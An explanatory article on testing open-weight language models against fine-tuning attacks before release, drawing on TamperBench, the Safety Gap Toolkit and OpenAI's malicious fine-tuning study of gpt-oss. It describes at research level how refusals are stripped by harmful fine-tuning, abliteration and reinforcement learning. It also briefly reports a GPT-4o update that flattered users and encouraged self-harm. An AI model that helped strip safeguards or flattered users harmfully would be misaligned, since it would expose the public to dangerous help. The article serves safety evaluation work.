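# Fine-Tuning Attack Tests as a Release Standard for Open-Weight AI Models

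## What is a fine-tuning attack suite?

A fine-tuning attack suite is a fixed, documented set of attempts to remove an AI model's safeguards, or bring out dangerous abilities in it, by changing the model itself. A tester runs the attacks on copies of the model and scores every copy by the same rules. The method matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. By running the attacks before release, a developer learns what some of those modifications will produce.

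### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model produces text by passing its input through many layers of arithmetic with stored numbers, called weights. A large model has billions of weights, and training gradually adjusts them until the output is close to what the trainers want. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes them as the numbers that represent a model's knowledge. This is roughly right, since anyone who has the file of weights has the model. People often call open-weight releases "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the governance group Concordia AI, distinguishes the two terms because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code. However, people can train the model further without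 the original data or code.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It adjusts the model's weights using new examples or a reward for answers of a chosen kind. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and somebody else might use the same process to train that model on examples of compliance with dangerous requests.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the update contains as many numbers as the model does. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in this way at 1.2 terabytes. The paper's method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, reduces the number of trained values by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and adds their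 product BA to W. The number r is far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, a size that occurs in GPT-3, LoRA with r = 4 adjusts 98,304 numbers, compared with about 151 million in full fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues applied this to only some of the matrices in GPT-3. That cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and reduced memory use to 350 gigabytes. The saved change took up 35 megabytes. In their experiments, the quality matched or beat full fine-tuning. After training, anyone can add BA into W, and the modified model runs as fast as the original.

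LoRA makes fine-tuning cheaper for an attacker, but not free, because the frozen weights still have to fit in memory. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, and conclude that at the frontier this risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is only partly reassuring because, as they also note, a group that has done the work once can share its modified weights with everyone else.

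### Hosted models and published weights

People who use a hosted model send text to the provider's machines and get text back, but they don't have access to the model's weights. The provider can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

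A publisher of weights can still do a little after release. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, notes that taking a model off the download page slows its spread, and that releasing a safer replacement may make it obsolete sooner. But existing copies keep working, and a correction reaches only users who choose to install it, which an attacker has no reason to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest partly because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

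A developer may also publish a content filter alongside the weights. The filter may well protect careless or unskilled users, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out. A test of the company's own chatbot with its filters on therefore doesn't test the product an attacker will use. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) that under its release policy, the Chinese developer DeepSeek will approve hosted access and weight release separately and will test candidates for download with the service-layer protections off.

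*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and says the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Skill matters less once someone has uploaded a model with its safeguards already removed. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for models edited to remove their tendency to refuse.

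### Protections inside the weights

With the filters gone, the only protections left are those the developer built into the weights. There are two main methods for building them in, and they fail in different ways.

A refusal safeguard is training that makes a model decline harmful requests it could fulfil. The developer shows the model many such requests and rewards it for refusing, but the model keeps the underlying knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with an observation by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task revives them. Refusal training has the same weakness because it is largely fine-tuning. According to the UK AI Security Institute, even methods designed to resist tampering fail within minutes when the model is fine-tuned on dozens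 of examples.

Data filtering starts earlier, with the developer removing hazardous material from the training text so that the model does not learn it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology relevant to biological weapons. Their pipeline checks each document against a list of telltale terms and sends any document with two or more of them to a small classifier, which keeps or drops it. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught, about 8% of the main training set, including harmless biology. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and attacked them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

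That result comes from small research models and one field of knowledge. Even careful filtering of the training text also can't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. Harmful and useful abilities can also be hard to separate. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can keep out offensive hacking without also removing the knowledge that defenders need.

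Refusals and filtering call for different attacks. An attacker can remove refusals by changing how the model responds to requests it can already fulfil, but undoing filtering means teaching the model something it doesn't know, which requires suitable training material. A suite that contained only attacks on refusals could make a filtered model look safer than it is.

### One run, from start to finish

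*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source toolkit for such tests. The paper uses the term *tampering* for an attack on a model's weights or internal activations.

The tester first runs two tests on the unmodified candidate model. In the harm test, the model answers a set of harmful requests, and an automatic grader gives each answer a StrongREJECT score between 0 and 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it meets the request. In the general ability test, the model answers 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test of knowledge and reasoning. The tester then attacks a copy of the model, for example by LoRA training on harmful examples, and repeats both tests on the copy.

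A single attempt is weak evidence of how well a model resists a fine-tuning attack, because the result depends on settings such as the number of training steps and the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. A tester who chooses these settings badly will make a fragile model look robust. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a program to search over the settings, with 40 trials for each attack. They discard every trial in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by more than a tenth of its original value.

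This last rule, the utility constraint, excludes models that the attack has badly damaged. When the search optimized only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with any request, but it can't give much useful help. The highest harm score among the trials that meet the constraint is the result for that attack.

The tester then moves on to the next attack. TamperBench has nine attacks, which add up to 360 trials per model. Two imitate users who damage the safeguards by accident, and the other seven are malicious. The main result is the worst score from any attack, since an attacker needs only one that works. Hossain and colleagues also report the average over the malicious attacks, as a rough sign of how long an attacker might have to search.

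The researchers tested 21 open-weight models this way, none with more than 8 billion parameters. Other researchers had added special defences to five of them. All 21 had a worst score above 0.74, and shorter trials on a 32-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results. These results show that the attacks removed the models' refusals and left most of their general ability intact, but they do not establish that the models were dangerous. A very small model with no refusals may have little hazardous knowledge, and the grader rewards convincing answers without testing them in a laboratory.

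### Refusal rates before and after

Developers have commonly reported how often the published model refuses, but a release committee can't tell from that rate how much dangerous help the model would give after fine-tuning. Suppose models A and B each refuse 98 out of 100 requests for dangerous technical help. A's developer trained on unfiltered data and added refusals at the end. B's developer also added refusals, but first filtered dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker then fine-tunes both models until neither refuses anything. A now gives 70 usable answers out of 100, while B gives 5, and its other 95 are vague or wrong.

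Real measurements show the same thing. On one biology test in OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, recorded a score of 0.0 for the version meant for release, because it refused to answer, while a copy that they had fine-tuned for the purpose beat the human experts. In TamperBench, two versions of the model Mistral-7B started far apart, with harm scores of 0.31 and 0.64. After the attacks, every undefended model of about that size had a worst score between 0.86 and 0.90. (The lower starting score had little to do with safety, by the way: that version was simply poor at following instructions.)

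The refusal rate is still useful because it describes what people will encounter if they run the model unmodified, as most will.

### What a standard has to fix

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends that developers test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". As a principle this is hard to fault. As a rule for release it leaves nearly everything to the tester, who decides what is reasonable and what is feasible. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for such tests, and they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks from before the release. A standard that another laboratory could apply, and that an outsider could check, would have to settle at least these points:

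- The required result. The worst copy might have to stay below a fixed level of danger, or it might only have to add little to what people can already do with other open models. The same test result can pass one of these rules and fail the other.
- Coverage, meaning which attacks the suite must contain. Safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another, so a short list invites developers to train against the list.
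- The attack budget: how much compute, data, expertise and search over settings the tester must spend. With enough fine-tuning on enough data anyone can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues observe, so a pass means something only together with the effort that it withstood.
- Measurement. This includes the tests for harm and for general ability, and also how much general ability a copy may lose before its result stops counting. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed their limit from 10% to 20%, the harm scores rose further.
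- Upkeep. Researchers keep finding new attacks, while the published weights stay as they are. Somebody has to decide when the suite changes, and what a pass under the old version is still worth for a model that nobody can take back.

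## What must the tests show before release?

Someone has to decide which attack-suite scores are acceptable for publishing the weights, preferably before seeing any scores, because a developer that chooses the criterion afterwards can usually find one that its model passes. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an organization usually sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compares its findings with them.

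Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common standard for when to release model weights, and noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A standard could require that a model have durable safeguards, that it pose little danger in absolute terms, or that it add little danger beyond what is already available.

### Three pass criteria

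All of these need a figure for the most that an attacker can get out of the model. Let S be the score on a test of dangerous capability, with higher scores meaning more danger, and suppose that every attack has a cost. The worst-case capability at budget B is then:

W(B) = the maximum of S over all attacks that cost at most B

Leaving the model unchanged counts as an attack that costs nothing, so W(0) is the published model's score. W(B) can't fall as B grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use the cheaper attacks. Treating cost as a single number is a simplification, since attacks also take data, expertise and time. A suite runs only some of the possible attacks, so its worst score may underestimate W(B).

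Under a durability criterion, the safeguards must survive every attack up to a stated budget B, so that W(B) stays close to W(0). This assumes that the attackers who matter can't spend much more than B, and that nobody with a larger budget will remove the safeguards and share the resulting model. It also assumes that the model was acceptable as published. A model with no safeguards would pass because an attack has nothing to remove. The criterion therefore also needs a limit on W(0).

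An absolute criterion sets a threshold T and requires W(B) to stay below it. A model can meet this criterion either because its safeguards hold or because it has too little knowledge to be dangerous. Choosing T is hard because the threshold is meaningful only if the tester can connect test scores with harm in the world. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without an AI model. Few developers have stated a limit that others can check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in externally verifiable terms.

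A marginal criterion compares the candidate with what people can already use, and allows release if the candidate adds no more than a small amount of risk, d. The idea comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which defines the marginal risk of an open model as how much it increases the risk of intentional misuse beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. This criterion assumes that the existing risk is tolerable, or at least that holding back one more model won't lower it.

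### When a release depends on its safeguards

A model passes, regardless of what happens to its safeguards, if a tester removes every refusal, trains it on the best hazardous material the budget allows, and still gets a score well below T. The developer may still want refusals for ordinary users, but the release decision doesn't depend on them. Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning in their "green zone", the category for full open release. A model belongs there only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the published version and the uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions that may follow.

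Now suppose that T is 65 and the stripped model scores 80. Only the safeguards keep the published version under the threshold, and they work only against attackers whose budget is too small to remove them. For such a model, the absolute criterion becomes a durability criterion. As Tse and colleagues point out, the remaining risk depends largely on whether the safety training survives further training.

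It therefore makes sense to test the stripped model first. If it is harmless, the developer can skip the much harder job of proving that the safeguards will last.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a model's apparent harmlessness comes from its safeguards. It defines the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model ready for release and the same model without its safeguards. "Effective dangerous capabilities" means the ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests.

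A direct test would need realistic dangerous requests and expert answers to them. The researchers knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They instead measured the model's willingness to comply and its knowledge separately, then multiplied the results. To measure willingness, they generated 1,111 harmful questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and used an automatic grader to count how often the model complied. To measure knowledge, they used WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but mostly harmless material. Models rarely refuse these questions, and if one does, the toolkit still takes whichever of the four options has the highest probability under the model.

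They tested five sizes of Meta's Llama-3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. One attack was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Another was abliteration, the editing-out of refusals, which needs no training. Multiplying the accuracy and compliance rates that Dombrowski and colleagues report for biology gives these scores for Llama:

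| Parameters | As published | After harmful fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (Llama-3.3) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | no usable version |

The scores after fine-tuning rise at every step, while most published versions score close to zero. Someone who tested only the published models would hardly see the growth. The attacks left accuracy on WMDP almost unchanged, so the knowledge was already in the weights.

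Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with scale, which is right as a trend, though the increase is uneven. Under fine-tuning, the gap is 0.53 at 8 billion parameters, 0.49 at 70 billion and 0.65 at 405 billion. The 70-billion figure is lower because the published model already complied with 18% of the biology requests. In the Qwen family, abliteration opened a gap of about 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 at both 32 and 72 billion, partly because the larger models refused more often before the attack.

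The numbers can't serve as a threshold. A model that complied with everything and guessed on every question would score about 0.25 without knowing anything. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may overestimate the danger if a model is worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. The result is still a warning for a developer planning a larger model, because if refusal training is the only safeguard, it has more harmful capability to hold back with each increase in size. Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the gap before training begins, when the developer can still change the model's size.

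### A worked example

In a hypothetical example on a scale from 0 to 100, a candidate model scores 40 as published and 58 after the worst attack in the suite. The absolute threshold is 65. The best open model already available scores 55 as published and 60 after the same attack.

The candidate fails a strict durability criterion because the attack raised its score by 18 points, to 58. It passes the absolute criterion by 7 points. The marginal result depends on whether the tester also attacks the existing model. The candidate scores 3 points higher than the untouched version (58 vs. 55) but 2 points lower than the attacked version (58 vs. 60).

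The attacked version of the existing model is usually the fairer baseline. Anyone who can remove the candidate's safeguards can remove the existing model's too, and people without the skill can look for a copy that someone else has modified. But the comparison is fair only if the tester puts equal effort into attacking both models. A developer that tries forty attack settings on a rival's model and five on its own will make its own look safer than it is.

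Random error also matters more here. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so neither +3 nor −2 is clearly different from zero.

A marginal comparison was central to the release of Inkling, an open-weight model from the American developer Thinking Machines. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company explains that it didn't treat refusals as a durable safeguard. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them comparable to existing open-weight models on tests of dangerous capability. In that account, the company doesn't specify whether it fine-tuned the other models too. It acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify wider access or how uncertainty should affect the decision.

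### The argument over marginal risk

The case for a marginal criterion is that if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one prevents little harm and deprives the public of whatever good it would have done. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, but that comparing two models may still be informative. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

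However, releasing a second model with the same score as an existing one can still add risk. Williams and colleagues were writing about companies that weaken their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, but the conditions they list apply to open weights too. For the second model to add no risk, attackers would have to know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. A famous, convenient model can therefore add risk even if an obscure model that is awkward to run has the same score.

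A marginal test should compare the two values of W(B) at several budgets, because a new model that adds nothing at a large budget may add a great deal at a small one. For example, an existing model might reach 60 only on a cluster of expensive machines, while the new one reaches 60 on a single machine. Thinking Machines took some account of cost by asking whether Inkling's accessibility, capacity for customization or use of images and audio made harmful capabilities easier to use.

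The choice of baseline can predetermine a test's result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' policies found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether a company may include its own earlier models in the baseline. It also recommends stating the permitted increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

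#### Small steps add up

The most serious objection is that a post-AI baseline rises with every release. Suppose, in the invented case, that each new model may score up to 3 points higher than the best one before it. The best existing model scores 60 after the attack, so the next may score 63 and the one after that 66, which is over the threshold of 65 even though both releases passed. After n releases the score can reach 60 + 3n, and the marginal criterion sets no upper limit.

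Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, calls it "risk creep" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects justifying an open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, calling this a "slippery slope". Standards could also drop suddenly, since the least careful developer can set the risk baseline for everyone else, and that baseline doesn't come back down because nobody can withdraw open weights.

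One reply is to fix the baseline at a date, so that the whole increase since then counts against every model. The Frontier Model Forum says fixed baselines are consistent but warns that they could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Fixing the baseline also replaces the marginal criterion with an absolute threshold. If the baseline is a constant C, requiring W(B) − C to be at most d is the same as requiring W(B) to be at most C + d.

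Another reply is to add a fixed ceiling to the marginal test. If passing either test is enough, the drift continues, because small additions can carry a series of models past the ceiling. If every model must pass both, the drift stops at the ceiling, but a model could fail for improving greatly on very weak predecessors even though it is far below any dangerous level.

It would be better to use the ceiling to decide whether a model can be released, and the marginal result to decide how much scrutiny it gets first. Tse and colleagues already use comparisons to set the level of scrutiny. They recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for models well below it.

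An existing open model may already be over the ceiling. Defenders of the marginal criterion have their best argument in this case, because refusing another release may achieve very little. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which covers its models in general, allowed weaker safeguards in a comparable situation if the company announced the change, judged that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase, and stayed more protective than the other developer. The last condition means little for open weights if attackers can remove both sets of safeguards. A standard could still allow an exception, provided that the developer states publicly that its model is over the ceiling and shows why it adds little at every relevant budget. Without those conditions, once one developer ignored the ceiling, others could routinely exceed it too.

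A fixed ceiling can be revised later. Tse and colleagues make the tolerable level depend partly on society's resilience, for example on whether DNA suppliers screen their orders, so better defenses could justify raising the ceiling. A competitor's release would not justify raising it, because it doesn't make society better protected.

### How much room to leave below the threshold

A candidate that scores 64 against a threshold of 65 passes, but this should not reassure anyone, because the score is an estimate and the release decision is permanent. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need lower thresholds than hosted ones because a hosted service can reduce some of the risk by restricting access and monitoring use. A standard should specify whether its threshold already includes this adjustment, and should make a separate allowance for uncertainty in the test.

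Part of the allowance is for measurement error, including mistakes by the grader. A larger part is for attacks that the tester didn't run or ran badly. Dombrowski and colleagues' results give an idea of how large that part should be. Switching from harmful fine-tuning to abliteration raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's biology score from 0.53 to 0.73. A suite with only the fine-tuning attack would have missed that 0.20 increase. The 405-billion model's score of 0.68 is probably too low for the same reason, since the smaller 70-billion model reached 0.81 after abliteration.

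The margin must also cover what happens after release. Attack methods improve, computing gets cheaper, and people combine old models with new search tools or other models. The test is also only a stand-in for real harm, so a model may be more or less useful to an attacker than its score suggests. Trying more attacks, however, can only raise the maximum score or leave it unchanged, so their effects won't cancel out as random errors tend to.

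It is therefore safer to add the allowances together. Suppose the tester in the invented case allows 3 points for measurement error, 5 for untried attacks and 4 for later improvements. The candidate's score rises from 58 to 70, which is over the threshold of 65. To pass, the developer would need a measured score below 53, or better evidence to justify smaller allowances. Running more kinds of attack is one way to get that evidence, but it may also raise the measured score.

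## How have developers tested their own releases?

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know how capable a determined attacker could make the model, and whether the result would go beyond what people could already get elsewhere. They later presented the study at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

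### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The study assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data, has good training infrastructure and can spend seven figures in US dollars on computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can train an existing one substantially further.

Wallace and colleagues simulated this attacker mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They ran it on the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few outsiders have anything as good, so in this respect the test was probably harsher than a real attack. However, the researchers didn't report what the training cost, so outsiders can't tell how much of a seven-figure budget OpenAI used.

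The tests covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three risk categories that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The researchers skipped the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the danger level and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. They fine-tuned only the 120b model because it was the more capable of the two.

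This danger level is called "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats.

### Removing refusals and adding skills

In the first of the attack's two parts, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with minor changes to the training settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

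The researchers then tried to make the model better at the dangerous work itself. For biology, they trained it to alternate between reasoning and browsing the web, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing raises scores on biological risk tests. The training data combined public biology question sets, specialist material from inside OpenAI and web-research tasks. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers therefore had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, insert errors into existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They note that assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

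For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer, with common security tools installed. They trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to recover hidden text. The model could browse the web here too, but the researchers blocked every site they could find that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

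### Results in biology

OpenAI ran four main biology tests. Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn only by working in the field. In ProtocolQA, the model must find the error in a published laboratory protocol. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but uses 52 protocols that scientists wrote from their own laboratory work and that are not available online.

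A machine-written summary of the study by Wallace and colleagues lists these scores, in percent. The last column gives the expert baselines that OpenAI published.

| Test | gpt-oss without refusals | After browsing and biology training | o3 without refusals | Best rival open model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | about 20 |
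| Tacit knowledge | 67.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 63 or 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 22.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 42 or 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 36.4 |

The scores fit the researchers' description of their results, except on the tacit knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues say the fine-tuned model finished one point ahead of o3 on that test, but in the listed scores it is about one point behind. OpenAI also names o3 as the best performer on this test in its model card, which reports results for the final release instead of the slightly earlier version used in the study. A one-point difference means little, because some of the tests have margins of error several points wide.

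The fine-tuned model was good at answering written questions but poor at working out why an experiment had failed. On Gryphon Free Response, the published version scored zero, and removing the refusals accounts for most of the fine-tuned model's increase. Browsing and biology training together added another 9 points. On TroubleshootingBench they added only 2, and the model stayed more than 10 points below the experts. On the tacit knowledge test, the researchers also tried having the model answer several times and taking the most common answer, but this didn't help.

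SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model some longer tasks and probed it by hand. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the model less reliable than o3 overall, and its answers less deep.

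### Results in cybersecurity

The extra training hardly helped with hacking. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The final score was 3 percentage points below o3's, according to OpenAI.

Wallace and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the small gains on the hacking tests. Removing refusals and adding a browser had helped most in biology, but the original model never refused the hacking tests, and the browser was of little use in them. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and the developers had already worked hard on those in the original training. The researchers also tried training on examples of successful solutions and having the model choose among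 several next steps. No method improved the score by more than four points.

They also estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching downloaded software for weaknesses, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

A second test used simulated computer networks in which the model had to complete a whole attack unaided. Every model, including o3, scored 0%. Wallace and colleagues report some successes when testers gave the models a rough plan as a hint, but OpenAI reports in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints. The different versions of gpt-oss may account for this discrepancy, but neither OpenAI document explains it. It didn't affect the release decision, because OpenAI's main measure was the score without hints. It would matter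 more for a release standard, because a model that succeeds with a rough plan may need only a moderately skilled human partner.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results inside the company, concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field.

### Training on half as much biology data

As a precaution, OpenAI had filtered some harmful material out of gpt-oss's original training data and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual share. To test whether the reduction made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that had received the full share. After they removed the refusals from both models in the same way, the two did about equally well on biology.

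Given this result, halving the data is unlikely to be enough. The result doesn't show that filtering fails, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents, and O'Brien and colleagues got much stronger results by removing the hazardous material itself. The two models compared may also differ in other ways. A controlled experiment would train the same model twice and change only the data.

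Wallace and colleagues suggest that if removing the data weakened the model so little, attackers may not gain much by putting it back. But they didn't test this, and they list further training on the missing documents among the methods that might have produced a more dangerous model.

### Whose worst case?

OpenAI's second question was whether gpt-oss added much to the danger from existing open models. To answer it, OpenAI compared a heavily trained gpt-oss with rivals that it had not trained at all. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking also had no browser in OpenAI's own tests. In the web version of the model card, OpenAI notes that when these models refused the Gryphon questions, testers used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusals.

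Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst case, and the direction of the error is easy to work out. Let G be the worst-case score of gpt-oss and R the true worst-case score of the best rival. The tester measures a lower rival score, R₀, because nobody has attacked the rival properly. Then:

G − R₀ ≥ G − R

The measured gap overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger. OpenAI still concluded that the addition was small, and a fairer comparison would probably have supported that conclusion more strongly.

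The scores allow a rough estimate of the error. On ProtocolQA, browsing and biology training raised gpt-oss's score by 5.7 points to 28.2. The same gain would have raised DeepSeek R1's score to 29.5, erasing gpt-oss's apparent lead. On TroubleshootingBench, the same assumption adds only 2 points to the rival's score, and gpt-oss still leads by about 5. Another model might gain more or less than gpt-oss from the same training.

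Even without malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did significantly better than its rivals on TroubleshootingBench, which covers practical laboratory problems whose answers aren't online. That lead deserves some weight, and Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability. Their conclusion that it didn't substantially advance the frontier is reasonable, but it depends on averaging this test with others on which a rival matched or beat gpt-oss.

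A mistake in G could push the estimate the other way. The researchers say a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, because their datasets were small, the surrounding software was simple, and they didn't combine the model with others. If better methods would add 5 points to gpt-oss's score and 2 to the best rival's, the true gap would be 3 points wider than the gap measured without those improvements. Leaving the rivals unmodified therefore doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate, although it probably produced one in this case.

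The answer also changed while OpenAI was still testing. At first, DeepSeek R1 was the main open model for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI added them to its own tests, but SecureBio had already finished its analysis. OpenAI relied on the two newer models when it concluded that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the state of the art. If it had released the same weights a few weeks earlier, its case for that conclusion would have been weaker.

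### What the outside reviewers changed

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers saw an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data. The results they saw came from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the final experiments on gpt-oss.

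METR (2025) published an account of its review in October, about two months after the release. OpenAI had limited the reviewers to suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea or consider every route to a dangerous model. For example, OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker didn't cover the possibility that a biology company might retrain gpt-oss on a large scale for legitimate work and publish the result, giving an attacker a better starting point.

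METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests that OpenAI used at the time. If gpt-oss did the same, ProtocolQA might be the only result keeping it below High. METR therefore asked OpenAI to check that the test was sound and to train the model on more tasks like those in the test.

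OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and ran all the models again. It also added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, described the assumed attacker more clearly, showed how scores changed with more attempts, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. These are substantial improvements, since a low score on protocol debugging is better evidence that a model lacks the ability if the model has practiced the task.

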